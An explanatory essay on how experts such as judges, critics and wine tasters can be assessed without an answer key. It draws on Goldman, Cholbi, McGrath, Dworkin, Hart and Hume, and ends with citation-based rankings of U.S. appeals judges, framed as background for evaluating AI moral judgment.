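# Recognizing expertise without ground truth: judges, critics and connoisseurs, and what their assessment teaches about AI moral judgment

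## What it means to recognize an expert without an answer key

In many fields people rank one another as better or worse judges, and how they can do so depends on whether anyone can find out the right answers afterwards. In weather forecasting, this is easy. If a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of rain tomorrow, anyone can check the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred days they can compute her score without knowing any meteorology. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability she gave and o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 on a wet day and 0.81 on a dry one, and the forecaster with the lower average over the same days did better.

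Appellate judges, who review the decisions of lower courts, have no answer key to be checked against. Suppose a judge holds that a statute on "vehicles" covers electric scooters. No later event will show whether she was right. A higher court may reverse her, but its decision is also a judgment and may itself be wrong. Lawyers still talk with confidence about great judges and mediocre ones, and critics, wine tasters, art dealers and editors do the same in their own trades. People have long asked what these rankings are based on, and the question now also applies to studies that grade the moral judgment of AI systems.

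Five terms help to keep the evidence apart:

- *Ground truth* is a correct answer that someone can establish independently of the judgment under assessment, such as whether it rained.
- A *proxy* is something measurable that people use in place of a quality they cannot measure directly, such as the number of times later courts cite a judge's opinions.
- *Reliability* is how closely one judge repeats the same verdict on the same item. A taster who gives a wine 91 points in the morning and 84 in the afternoon, from the same bottle, has little of it.
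- *Agreement* is how closely different judges' verdicts on the same item match, as when two editors separately turn down the same manuscript.
- *Validity* is whether a verdict or measure tracks the quality it purports to track. A taster who marks down every bottle with a screw cap may be perfectly consistent, and may agree with colleagues who share the habit, without tracking anything in the glass.

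Anyone can measure reliability and agreement without an answer key. Validity is where the trouble lies. (Philosophers who write about expertise often call a person "reliable" when they mean that she is likely to be right. In the terms above, that is validity.)

### Why the answer key may be missing

Sometimes there is no fact of the matter, as when one diner likes coriander and another finds it soapy. Sarah McGrath, a moral philosopher at Princeton, used taste as an example of this in *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, saying that it makes no sense to start liking a dish because a friend calls it good. If a whole field is like this, its critics can't be assessed for accuracy, but one can still ask whether a critic applies her own standards consistently and whether readers who share her tastes are glad they followed her advice. How much of art and law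 is like this is disputed, and two of the main positions are David Hume's account of "true judges" and the right-answer thesis about hard legal cases.

In other cases the fact exists but nobody can check it. Somebody painted the unsigned panel, whether or not any record survives, so an attribution can be right or wrong. The useful evidence of an expert's accuracy is indirect. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described a juror who must choose between two eyewitnesses to a crime the juror did not see. The juror can find out from other people whether each witness was at the scene, and can look at tests of their eyesight. An art historian could similarly test a colleague by covering the signatures on documented paintings and asking who painted them. Waiting can also help, since a new instrument or a newly discovered letter may supply the missing fact.

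The remaining possibility is that later judgments may help to make the answer correct. Suppose an editor rules in an influential style guide that a certain compound takes no hyphen. Newspapers follow the guide, schools follow the newspapers, and twenty years later the unhyphenated form is correct. That alone doesn't show that the editor had foresight, because her ruling helped to cause the change. To assess her expertise, we should look at whether writers adopted the ruling because they found it useful or because they had no choice.

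Some answers in such fields can still be better than others. Constructivists in ethics hold that correct moral answers come from a procedure of reasoning, such as asking whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. As McGrath pointed out to Pierson and Gibert, constructivists also hold that a person can carry out the procedure badly. Some people can therefore be better at it than others, and evidence about how a person reasons becomes evidence about her competence.

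A single question can mix these situations. Whether the statute covers scooters may depend partly on what the legislators had in mind (a fact, though perhaps a lost one), partly on how later courts interpret the word, and partly on a choice that nothing determines. So anyone who cites later approval as proof that a judge was good is assuming something about which situation the judge was in.

### The credentials problem

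Plato raised the layperson's side of the matter. In the *Charmides*, as Goldman recounts, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell someone who pretends to be a doctor from someone who is one. In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi applied the worry to moral experts under the name of the credentials problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who need a moral expert's advice are non-experts, since a moral expert has no need to seek out the expertise of others.
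2. To tell a genuine moral expert from a pretender, one must be able to determine whether the candidate's advice about complex moral situations is correct.
3. Non-experts lack the knowledge to determine that.
4. So the people who need a moral expert cannot identify one.

The conclusion holds whether or not moral experts exist, and a good definition does not help. Suppose everyone accepted that a moral expert gives reliably correct advice, can justify it adequately and is moved by it herself. A non-expert still could not apply that definition, because she could not tell which advice was correct.

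The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is false for experts in general. A farmer who can't assess a forecast when he hears it on Monday can still check it against Tuesday's weather. For the argument to work for morality, somebody has to show that moral judgments can't be checked later in a similar way.

McGrath's independent-check argument is meant to show this. In a 2008 paper, she wrote that for moral questions we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who is getting things right. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) quotes and contests that paper. McGrath illustrated the contrast with examples she gave to Pierson and Gibert. Rival weather apps may use different theories, but their users can see whether it rains. Rival cobblers may disagree about how to make a shoe, but their customers know which shoes are comfortable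 and last. The moral philosophers Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, also have theories that yield different answers, but an onlooker can decide which of them is right only by using her own moral judgment, which is what she was hoping to improve on.

The interviewers raised a nasty consequence of this with McGrath. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good navigator by noticing who reaches their destination, but someone with terrible moral judgment will tend to choose experts who agree with him, and their judgment will be terrible too. McGrath agreed that this is a deep problem.

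Another reason McGrath gave in 2008 is that philosophers still disagree after long and careful work. This reason seems weaker by itself, because disagreement shows that some of the philosophers are wrong but not that outsiders could never find out which. The disagreement is so hard to resolve because there is no independent check on their answers. McGrath thinks that moral questions have correct answers and that some people may be much better at finding them, but that, as things stand, we are in no position to say who they are.

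### What a novice can go on

Goldman's paper is about experts of every kind, and he was more hopeful than Cholbi. He asked how a layperson, while remaining a layperson, could be justified in trusting one of two rival experts over the other, and he listed five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other putative experts;
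- appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning people who assess the experts, with formal credentials as a special case;
- signs of interest or bias;
- past track records.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best of these. They come first here because several of the others depend on them. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether one would occur, but on the day anyone in the street will know. A statement can therefore be "esoteric" (a novice can't check it) when the expert makes it, and "exoteric" (a novice can check it) later. The same is true when a mechanic says which repair will get a car running. If someone keeps making esoteric statements that later prove true, novices can infer that she knows something, even if they never learn how she does it.

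Without an answer key, we can't check an expert's judgment against what we later observe. Nobody can tell by looking at the street whether the statute covers scooters, and that will still be true in 2130. If the law is settled by then, it will be because courts have ruled on it, whereas we can confirm a predicted eclipse by watching the moon cross the sun.

Without an answer key, credentials and endorsements from other experts also become weaker evidence of expertise. Goldman reasoned that once novices have verified a few experts directly, they can extend their trust to the pupils those experts trained and the colleagues they vouch for. If novices cannot verify any experts directly, they have no basis for extending trust this way. A diploma then shows only that the certifiers judged that the candidate shares their methods and basic beliefs. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, by Bina,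 Bonicalzi and Croce, cites a survey of more than four thousand philosophers that illustrates the difficulty. Almost 40 percent credited philosophers with superior analytical skills in moral matters, and almost another 50 percent credited them with both those skills and better knowledge of what is right to do in particular cases. The respondents may be correct, but their opinion is not much use to someone who does not yet know whether to trust philosophers on moral matters.

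Agreement fares better, on conditions. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. Goldman's proof compares likelihoods. Let H be the claim at issue, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The weight of X's opinion alone is

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

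Learning that Y also believes H multiplies this by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Suppose X would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, so his opinion counts 2 to 1 in favor. If Y follows X nine times in ten whether or not H is true, her agreement adds a ratio of 0.9/0.9, and the evidence stays at 2 to 1. If Y has the same abilities as X and investigates separately, her agreement adds another ratio of 2, and the evidence rises to 4 to 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if she was in a position to catch X's mistake. Goldman added that Y may meet this condition even after hearing X's reasons, provided she tests them herself.

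A novice can often investigate that kind of independence without an answer key, by asking who trained whom, who had read whose opinion, and who would have been penalized for dissenting. But she cannot use the same method to check whether the experts' beliefs respond to the facts. Goldman wrote that if scientists' beliefs came entirely from negotiation with one another and never from nature, their agreement would be no evidence for anything. In fields without ground truth, experts' beliefs might really form this way.

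Without an answer key, a novice can also get some evidence from the experts' arguments. She can seldom judge their premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman called this dialectical superiority and took it as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He warned against reading much into quickness and polish, since a well-coached witness has both. Experts who argue better are plausibly right more often, but we can't test that here because there is no track record.

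Evidence of bias holds up best without an answer key. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A reader can see this gap without knowing how good any of the drugs are. The gap does not by itself prove distortion, because companies might choose to sponsor studies of their more promising products, but it is a good reason to examine company-sponsored reports more closely. Evidence of bias can only reduce trust in an expert, so it cannot help a reader choose between two experts who are both disinterested, or who share a bias with their whole discipline.

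### Whether partial checks are enough

The obvious reply to Cholbi and McGrath is that we can rank judges without a full answer key. McGrath herself partly accepts this. She told Pierson and Gibert that moral expertise seems to differ from other expertise in degree, since we do get some feedback on moral questions, as when unrest in a society gives us some evidence that the society is unjust. She has also described a private sort of track record. If I have repeatedly come to accept your view after thinking over our disagreements, I have some reason to trust you on the questions where we still disagree.

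Sherman argued that even if nobody can certify moral experts, we can have good reason to think some people are more likely to be wrong, because they rely on false information or bad arguments, or because they have money at stake. McGrath had already accepted that abolitionists, for example, could reasonably think financial interests in the slave trade were skewing their opponents' moral judgment. We know that money distorts other kinds of views, and it would be odd if moral views were exempt, even though no independent check shows that it distorts them in particular.

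One can turn such checks into a list of capacities. Bina and colleagues discuss one such list by the philosophers Schaefer and Savulescu, who say a moral judge should be logically competent, understand moral concepts, know the relevant facts, be open to revising her opinions, understand other people's situations and avoid bias. Logical consistency is easy to test. A man might believe that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, however mild the corruption, that his favorite politician is mildly corrupt, and that she deserves no punishment. He has to give up at least one of these beliefs, and an observer can tell him so without knowing which one is false.

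Consistency alone, however, is not enough to identify an expert. Sherman grants the philosopher Killoren's point that most defenses of slavery could probably be made logically consistent. McGrath objects that attentive undergraduates would meet Singer's similar list of criteria after an introductory course, and that professors who far exceed those criteria still contradict one another.

Clear cases provide some of the evidence of good judgment that consistency doesn't. A judge who sees nothing wrong with torture for amusement, or who reads a ban on cars as permitting red ones, has failed, and we can say so with more confidence than we have in any theory of ethics or law. Like the eyesight test for Goldman's witnesses, such cases check an ability on items where the answer is not in doubt. But someone has to choose the cases, and a slaveholding society might well have listed slavery as clearly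 permissible. Doing well on clear cases also suggests that a judge will do better than others on contested ones only if both require the same abilities, which is plausible for eyesight and much less certain for moral or legal judgment.

So partial checks allow a rough ranking. They are good at identifying people whose judgment nobody should rely on, but less good at distinguishing between stronger candidates. That may be enough for an editor choosing a reviewer, or a competition dropping its worst tasters. It would not help McGrath's onlooker decide whether to believe Singer or Korsgaard, since both would presumably pass every test on the list.

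## Whether hard cases in law and taste have right answers

Two judges may know the statutes, reason carefully and have nothing to gain from the result, and still decide the same appeal in opposite ways. Both would pass the partial checks that expose bad judges. Whether one of them is mistaken depends on whether the appeal had a right answer. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether such cases have right answers, and philosophers of art have asked a similar question about taste since at least the eighteenth century.

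### Dworkin's argument for right answers

A hard case is one in which competent lawyers disagree about the outcome even when they agree about what happened. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who taught at Oxford and New York University, defended the *right-answer thesis*, the claim that even hard cases have, at least nearly always, one correct outcome. He built up the argument over about ten years, in the essay "Hard Cases" (1975), in *No Right Answer?* (1978), and in the book *Law's Empire* (1986). Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

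1. Some legal concepts, such as a valid contract, settle what a judge must do. If a contract is valid, she has a duty, other things being equal, to enforce it. If it is not valid, she has a duty not to.
2. Lawyers leave no gap between "valid" and "not valid". They have no third category of half-valid contracts that a judge may enforce or ignore as she likes.
3. A statement of law is true if the best justification of the settled law makes a better case for it than for its opposite.
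4. Justifications can be better or worse in two ways: in how much of the settled law they fit, and in how good they are as political morality (how close they come to the rights that people really have).
5. A modern legal system contains so much settled law that two justifications demanding opposite outcomes will hardly ever fit it equally well. If they do, one will almost always be morally better.
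6. So nearly every case has a right answer.

In "Hard Cases", Dworkin invented a judge called Hercules, who has the superhuman learning and patience to justify the whole legal system at once. Real judges do a small part of his work. In a suit over a car accident, they look for principles that justify the earlier accident decisions, and they must be ready to look beyond those decisions if someone points out a conflict.

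Fit limits which readings of the law a judge can adopt, and morality guides her choice among those that remain. *Natural Law Revisited* (Dworkin, 1982) illustrates this with a novel in which each chapter has a different author. Suppose one of them receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol* and has to decide whether Scrooge was born wicked or became wicked in a greedy society. If the chapters about his childhood rule out inborn wickedness, she has to choose the second reading. If they allow both, she should pick the one that makes the better novel. Similarly, a judge should pick the reading that makes the law more just, but only from those that past decisions allow. She may believe in strong rights for consumers, but she can't claim to find them in a long, unbroken line of decisions in favor of companies that sold defective products.

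Dworkin thought judges could use a rough threshold for fit, but he warned them against treating it as fixed, because a reading that is far better morally may deserve a looser test. This makes the theory more realistic, but it also means that two careful judges can disagree about what counts as fit, what justice requires, and how much of one to give up for the other.

### The murdering heir

Dworkin's favorite example was a New York case about an inheritance. In 1880 Francis Palmer, a farmer, made a will leaving small sums to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, who was sixteen and feared that his grandfather would change the will, poisoned him. A jury convicted Elmer of murder, and the daughters sued to stop him from inheriting. They lost in two courts and won in the state's highest court in 1889.

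The New York Courts' official text of *Riggs v. Palmer* contains Judge Earl's majority opinion and Judge Gray's dissent. Earl conceded that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to Elmer, who had murdered the man who left it to him. But their purpose was to carry out the wishes of the dead, and Earl thought it inconceivable that the legislators had meant to reward a murderer. He recommended imagining that the lawmaker was present and asking him whether he had meant to include such a case. Earl also relied on an old common-law maxim that nobody may acquire property by his own crime.

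Gray replied that the legislature had laid down exactly how a will could be revoked, and that murder by an heir was not one of the ways. He wrote that he would not hesitate to side with the daughters if conscience could decide the case. But as the law stood, he argued, the majority was rewriting a dead man's will and adding to the punishment Elmer had already received for his crime.

The two judges drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. French and Roman law expressly barred murderers from inheriting, but New York had no such provision. Earl inferred that New York's legislators knew of those laws and thought the common-law maxims made a statute unnecessary. Gray inferred that the courts had no power to act without a statute.

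Gray's view fits the wording of the statute and an 1820 Kentucky decision that upheld a will even though its beneficiary had snatched it away to stop the owner from destroying it. Earl's view fits the rule that fraud can void a will, and a then-recent United States Supreme Court decision that a man who murders someone for the insurance money cannot collect it. Each judge would have to explain the precedents that favor the other. Most people today would find Earl's position more just, so Hercules would probably agree with him, though a Hercules who cared a great deal about predictable rules might not. In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin stressed that Earl and Gray were disagreeing about what the law already was, so if the right-answer thesis is true, one of them was wrong.

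Later opinion doesn't settle the question. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, a short history of the case, most American courts at first rejected the decision as judicial overreach. Courts have since cited it hundreds of times, and Benjamin Cardozo, one of the most admired American judges, held up Earl's opinion as a model. Someone who graded the two judges by other courts' views would have preferred Gray early on and would prefer Earl now.

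### Hart's gaps in the law

Dworkin was arguing mainly against H. L. A. Hart, his predecessor at Oxford. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart said that general words have an *open texture*, meaning that they apply clearly to some things and unclearly to others. If a town forbids vehicles in the park, the rule clearly covers a motorcycle, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart explained that the rule's makers had never thought about toy cars, so they had never decided whether the children's pleasure should outweigh everyone else's peace and quiet. A judge therefore has no earlier decision to discover and has to make one herself, a power Hart called judicial *discretion*.

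Dworkin's first objection was that Hart had looked only at rules. The law also contains principles, such as Earl's maxim about profiting from crime, and these can guide a judge where the rules run out. The philosopher David Brink, in the *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015), admires Dworkin but thinks this objection is not enough, because principles have an open texture too. In a 1960 New Jersey case, a car buyer had signed a contract that limited the manufacturer's liability to replacing defective parts, and a defect then injured his wife. The court allowed him to recover for her injuries, partly on the principle that courts must not be used as instruments of injustice. One can accept that principle and still wonder whether enforcing this contract would have been unjust.

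Hart made a related point in the Postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994 after his death. He admitted that he had said too little about principles, but argued that different principles often support opposite outcomes. Where the law doesn't rank them, he thought, a judge has to choose as a conscientious legislator would. She still needs general reasons for her choice, and the surrounding law limits her options.

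Dworkin also replied that a word can be vague without making the law uncertain. Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and Tom and Tim have signed a contract on a Sunday. The word is too vague to settle whether their contract is sacrilegious. But suppose the courts also have a rule that a vague statute changes the law only in cases its undisputed meaning covers. Then the contract is valid, even though the word is still vague. Dworkin used this rule only as an example and did not recommend it.

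This works up to a point, but real courts have no agreed rule for vague statutes. Some look to what legislators intended, others to the law's purpose or the ordinary meaning of the words. Dworkin accepted this. He suspected that people who appeal to vagueness are really moved by the simpler idea that there can't be a right answer when good lawyers disagree.

### Does disagreement show that there is no answer?

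Dworkin traced that thought to an assumption he called the *demonstrability thesis*. According to the thesis, a claim can't be true unless we could prove it to every rational person who understands it, once we know all the relevant physical facts and everything about how people behave and think. Anyone who accepts this must conclude that many hard cases have no right answer.

Dworkin rejected the thesis. One of his reasons, which he gave in *Natural Law Revisited*, is that it fails its own test, since nobody can prove the thesis itself to every rational person. His longer answer in *No Right Answer?* uses a literary game. Some Dickens scholars agree to discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person, and they can choose among several sets of rules:

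- Under the strictest rules, they may call a statement about David true only if Dickens wrote it or committed himself to it, and false only if he did the same for its denial. Most questions about David then have no answer.
- Under looser rules, they may add whatever would be very likely for a real boy with David's history.
- Under the loosest rules, they may call a statement true if it explains what David did and said better than its denial does.

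Dickens never wrote whether David Copperfield had a love affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth. Under the strictest rules of the game, the players can't answer the question either way. Under the loosest rules, they can give each other reasons, change their minds and recognize when an opponent has made a good point, though no experiment could settle the question. A philosopher who denies that such reasons exist will probably find that he has a view about Steerforth after listening to the players for an hour.

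Dworkin thought legal argument resembles the game with the loosest rules. That seems true of *Riggs*, where both judges looked well beyond the wording of the statute to purposes, precedents and the proper role of courts.

Brink adds that disagreement requires some shared subject matter. For example, a decades-old regulation might govern the handling of "toxic" substances, and chemists might since have revised their list of toxins. If the word had meant only "whatever is on the old list", the old and new chemists would be talking about different things and have nothing to disagree about. So a word can have a definite application even while people disagree about how it applies. This example favors the argument, though, because chemicals can be tested. The dispute over whether racially separate schools could be "equal" had no such test, and Brink himself says that his argument defeats only the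 inference from controversy to indeterminacy, so it doesn't show that nearly every case has an answer.

Dworkin did allow that some questions have no answer. One is whether David Copperfield had type A blood. Nothing in his story makes it more or less likely, so even under the loosest rules the players should refuse to say. Dworkin took the same view of whether Hamlet and Ophelia had been lovers before the play begins, because he thought the play is equally good either way. That reason comes from within literary criticism, and he thought a lawyer who says a case has no best answer owes a similar reason from within the law.

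Dworkin expected cases with no right answer to be "so rare as to be exotic" in a mature legal system. He added that nobody could refute him by searching the law reports for examples, since other lawyers would dispute every one. He is right, but he can't use examples from the reports to prove his view either, because a case whose right answer all lawyers accept isn't a hard case.

### Mackie and the problem of comparing values

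The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie criticized Dworkin in "The Third Theory of Law" (1977). Mackie believed there are no objective moral values. If he was right, and if the law in hard cases depends on which justification is morally best, then it depends on the moral outlook of whoever is judging.

Dworkin argued that American judges who sent escaped slaves back to their owners before the Civil War had overlooked principles of liberty and fair procedure in the constitutional system that counted against doing so. Mackie doubted that those principles belonged to the settled law any more than the political compromises that protected slavery did. We may be very glad when a judge decides in favor of liberty, but it doesn't follow that the law already required that decision.

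Dworkin replied by distinguishing two kinds of skepticism. Someone who doubts that Hamlet and Ophelia's relationship has a best interpretation is skeptical about one question within literary criticism, and gives reasons from literary criticism. Mackie's doubt comes from outside moral argument and covers all moral claims. Dworkin noticed that philosophers with such doubts still hold opinions about justice and argue for them. They treat these arguments much as a chess player treats chess, without thinking that anything cosmic depends on them. So Mackie could accept his own philosophy and still think, as a participant, that Earl had the better argument.

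This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Mackie's view makes legal argument pointless, but it is less useful to someone who wants to grade judges. If both judges argue well from different moral starting points, and nothing outside those starting points makes one of them correct, then an assessor who marks Gray down is only reporting that she shares Earl's starting point. *Dworkin, Hart and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective* (1979) partly reconciles the two theorists by suggesting that Dworkin treats legal rights and duties as questions within a legal system, while Hart describes the system from outside. A lawyer can accept both perspectives, but an assessor still has to decide whether to count a disagreement as an error by one of the judges.

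Incommensurable values raise a further difficulty that doesn't depend on Mackie's skepticism. Dworkin's premise 5 is about ties, which are rare because any small advantage breaks them. But the legal philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person may find neither of two careers better than the other, and then find that a slightly higher salary in one still doesn't make it the better choice. If the careers had been tied, the higher salary would have broken the tie. Fit and justice may be related in this way. Suppose Hercules thinks that neither Earl's view nor Gray's is better overall, and then finds one more minor precedent for Earl. He may well still think that neither view is better. John Finnis, another legal philosopher at Oxford, compared the search for the interpretation that is best in both fit and justice to looking for the English novel that is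 both the shortest and the most romantic.

Dworkin wrote in 1978 that if some hard cases have no right answer, the reason must lie in some "more problematic type of indeterminacy or incommensurability", and he admitted that he hadn't ruled out a good argument for such indeterminacy. He later argued that "neither is better" is a substantive claim that needs its own defense, whereas "I can't tell which is better" expresses uncertainty. That seems fair, but "one of them is better" is a substantive claim too, and the argument that ties are rare doesn't establish it if the values can't be measured on one scale. The right-answer thesis is therefore a reasonable working assumption for a judge, who has to look for the best answer anyway, but anyone who uses it to count her mistakes is relying on an unproven claim.

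### Hume's true judges

Stephen Guest, a legal philosopher who defends Dworkin in the same newsletter as Brink, thinks many people are too quick to say that questions of taste have no right answer. Preferring peanut butter to tuna in a sandwich is a matter of taste, but someone who sees no merit in a great Rembrandt seems to be missing something, and other people can give him reasons to look again.

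David Hume tried to explain how both could be true in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He thought that beauty is not in objects themselves but in the feelings of the people who look at them. Yet he also thought that it would be absurd to call John Ogilby, a minor poet, as good as Milton. His solution was to ask whose feelings should count. A fever spoils a person's sense of flavor, and many things can similarly spoil a person's response to a poem. Hume described a "true judge" by five marks:

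- good sense, so that she can follow how the parts of a work serve its purpose;
- delicacy, meaning that she notices small or mixed qualities that others miss;
- practice with the kind of art in question;
- experience in comparing works of different merit;
- freedom from prejudice, for example about the artist's nationality or her own friendships.

The standard of taste, for Hume, is the joint verdict of such judges.

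Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that his family has a gift for judging wine. Two of his kinsmen once tasted wine from a cask that was supposed to be excellent. Both thought it good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughed at them. When the cask was empty, its owners found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

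The key at the bottom of the cask in Hume's story is ground truth in the strict sense, because it was there whether or not anyone tasted it, and a bystander with no palate could see it. Critics of poetry have no such object to check their judgments against. Hume recognized this difference and wrote that if nobody had ever emptied the cask, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate, but harder to prove to the people who were laughing at them.

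The key shows only that the kinsmen could detect leather and iron. It doesn't show that the wine was otherwise good, or that a hint of leather makes a wine worse. Each kinsman also missed what the other had noticed, so before the cask was empty, a skeptic could have taken their disagreement as evidence that neither was tasting anything. He would have been wrong, because each had detected something that was in the wine.

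Hume thought that general principles could show that a critic was right, as the key in the cask did for the wine tasters. If a reader sees nothing wrong with a muddled plot, we can remind him of other stories he found confusing, agree with him on why they were confusing, and then show him the same fault here. If he is honest, he should conclude that he missed something. This is a real check, and good teachers of literature use it. But while the bystanders who laughed at the tasters only had to look into the cask, the reader has to accept both the principle and its application to this plot.

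### The circle, and Levinson's question

Hume's critics often say he argues in a circle, defining good art as what true judges approve and true judges as those who approve good art. If that were his whole theory, any clique could declare its favorites good and itself the true judges.

Peter Kivy, a philosopher of art, tried to break the circle in "Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle" (1967). He pointed out that we can recognize several of Hume's marks without first knowing which art is good. People show good sense in practical affairs as well as in criticism. They show delicacy when they detect a faint ingredient, as Sancho's kinsmen did, and they reveal prejudice in how they treat friends and rivals. Practice and comparison are harder to recognize this way, since Hume presumably wanted critics to practice on good works and compare them with worse ones. We can count how many plays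 a critic has seen without grading any of them, but seeing many bad plays may not be the training Hume had in mind.

So Kivy's reply does break the circle for at least some of the marks on the list. Hume said that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can dispute with evidence. This partly answers the credentials problem, because a novice can investigate some of the marks. It remains uncertain whether someone who has the marks will judge well. A person may have a fine palate, good sense and no prejudices and still have a poor sense of which novels are worth reading. To test whether the marks predict good judgment, we'd need an independent way of knowing which judgments are good.

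Hume's clear cases suggest some caution here. He thought the essayist Joseph Addison was obviously superior to John Bunyan, the author of *The Pilgrim's Progress*, just as Milton was to Ogilby. Many readers today would rank Bunyan above Addison, even though Hume, as far as anyone can tell, had most of his five marks of a good critic.

Jerrold Levinson, another philosopher of art, thought there was a more serious problem than the circle. In "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem" (2002), he asked why an ordinary person should care what ideal critics enjoy. Suppose a man loves detective stories and finds Henry James tedious. We tell him that people with greater delicacy, practice and good sense prefer James. He may believe us but reply that he is not one of those people, and ask why he should give up pleasures he has for pleasures that suit somebody else.

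Levinson's answer begins with masterworks, which he identified by their power to please people over long periods and in different cultures. Ideal critics are the people best at appreciating such works, so their enthusiasm for other works is good evidence that those works can also give unusually rewarding experiences. The man with the detective stories has a reason to try James again, because he would probably get more enjoyment from reading if he learned to read as the critics do.

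This lets a reader partly test a critic's advice for himself, by spending a few months on the books she recommends and seeing whether he is glad he did. But if he ends up loving James, he may have learned to see what was there, or he may just have acquired a new habit. And if he still dislikes James, the critic can always say that he hasn't practiced enough. Levinson's answer also relies on survival over time as a sign of merit, an assumption that needs its own defense.

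Hume accepted that some differences in taste are blameless, including those that come from temperament and age and some of those between countries. A man may prefer Ovid's love poems at twenty, Horace at forty, and the historian Tacitus at fifty. No standard makes any of these preferences a mistake, though there is one by which Milton is better than Ogilby.

### What would count as a mistake

Suppose a researcher wants to grade Earl and Gray on their decisions in *Riggs*. If Dworkin was right, at least one of the two judges was mistaken, and she could calculate a minimum error rate over many divided decisions from the disagreements alone. But to tell which judge was wrong, she would have to work out the best justification of New York law herself, and her answer would be another legal opinion that Gray could dispute. So even if Dworkin's right answers exist, they don't give her ground truth,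 because nobody can establish them independently of legal judgment.

If Hart was right, she should first separate the clear cases from the unclear ones. A judge who allows motorcycles under a ban on vehicles has made an error. When two judges disagree about the toy car, neither has made an error, so she can't use their disagreement to estimate how often either is wrong. But judges also disagree about which cases are clear. Gray thought the statute plainly decided *Riggs*. Earl agreed about its literal meaning but thought it just as plain that Elmer should lose.

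If the values were incommensurable, she would have only a partial ranking. She could say that some outcomes, such as giving Elmer's inheritance to the judge's cousin, are worse than every serious alternative, and mark down anybody who reaches them. She would have no basis for scoring one of the remaining outcomes above another.

Hume's theory implies that a critic should be tested in several ways. A researcher could add a trace of something to a wine and see whether the critic notices, find out how much wine the critic has tasted, and look for signs of favoritism. The researcher could then compare the critic's ratings with those of other people who passed the same tests. A critic would need to explain disagreeing with all of them about Milton, but not preferring Ovid to Horace.

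When a case has no right answer, a judge's quality can show only in how she decides it. A good judge of the toy car case would find out how fast the car goes and whom it disturbs, and she would listen to the neighbors as well as the parents. She would give a reason she is willing to apply to the next child with a similar car, and then do so even if that child is her own. A judge who tosses a coin might reach the same outcome without doing any of this. An outsider can check much of this process by looking at who got a hearing and whether similar cases ended in similar ways. It is harder for the outsider to tell whether the reason was good, because that takes the same kind of judgment she is trying to assess.

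## Court records as evidence: citations, reversals and output

An outsider who can't tell whether a judge's reasons were good can still use court records to count how many opinions she wrote, how often judges elsewhere cited them, and how often a higher court reversed her. These numbers are only proxies for the quality of her judgment, but anyone can check them, and legal scholars have used them to rank hundreds of judges.

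### The tournament of judges

The best-known ranking covers the United States courts of appeals, which sit between the federal trial courts and the Supreme Court. Most serve a region called a circuit. Three judges usually hear each appeal, and one writes the majority opinion. The others may add a dissent, or a concurrence, which accepts the result but gives separate reasons.

In *Choosing the Next Supreme Court Justice* (2004), the American law professors Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati proposed a "tournament" among federal appeals judges. They were tired of hearing politicians call every nominee highly qualified without giving evidence. They compared 98 active judges from twelve circuits and counted only opinions published from 1998 to 2000, so that nobody could win just by having served longer.

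Choi and Gulati started with output, the number of opinions each judge published, including concurrences and dissents. The average over the three years was 98. Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, both on the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, wrote 269 and 233. But some courts publish far more of their decisions than others. Judges on the Seventh Circuit averaged about 185 opinions, while those on the Third Circuit averaged about 60. Choi and Gulati therefore added the difference, 125.1, to the total of every Third Circuit judge, and made similar additions for the other circuits. This raised the total for Samuel Alito, who then sat on the Third Circuit, from 70 opinions to 195.1.

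This adjustment makes the circuit averages equal, but it still favors judges on courts that publish more. A Third Circuit judge who wrote twice as much as her average colleague would be 60 opinions above the common average, while a Seventh Circuit judge who did the same would be 185 above it. The adjustment also treats the gap between courts as mere custom, though Choi and Gulati thought Posner's own example had probably helped create his court's habit of publishing so much.

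Choi and Gulati next measured the quality of judges' opinions by counting citations from outside the author's circuit. Judges often have to cite precedents from their own circuit, however badly written, but they can choose whether to cite another circuit's. By May 2003 the average judge had 417 such outside citations, Posner had 1,406 and Easterbrook had 1,340.

A judge who writes more opinions tends to collect more citations, so these totals partly measure output again. Posner had 5.49 outside citations per majority opinion, barely more than the average judge's 5.14. Choi and Gulati rejected this kind of average because it penalizes a judge who writes several outstanding opinions and many minor ones. They instead counted citations to each judge's twenty most cited opinions. Sandra Lynch of the First Circuit came first with 734, and Posner came fourth with 570. His rank depends heavily on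 how one adjusts for the number of opinions he wrote.

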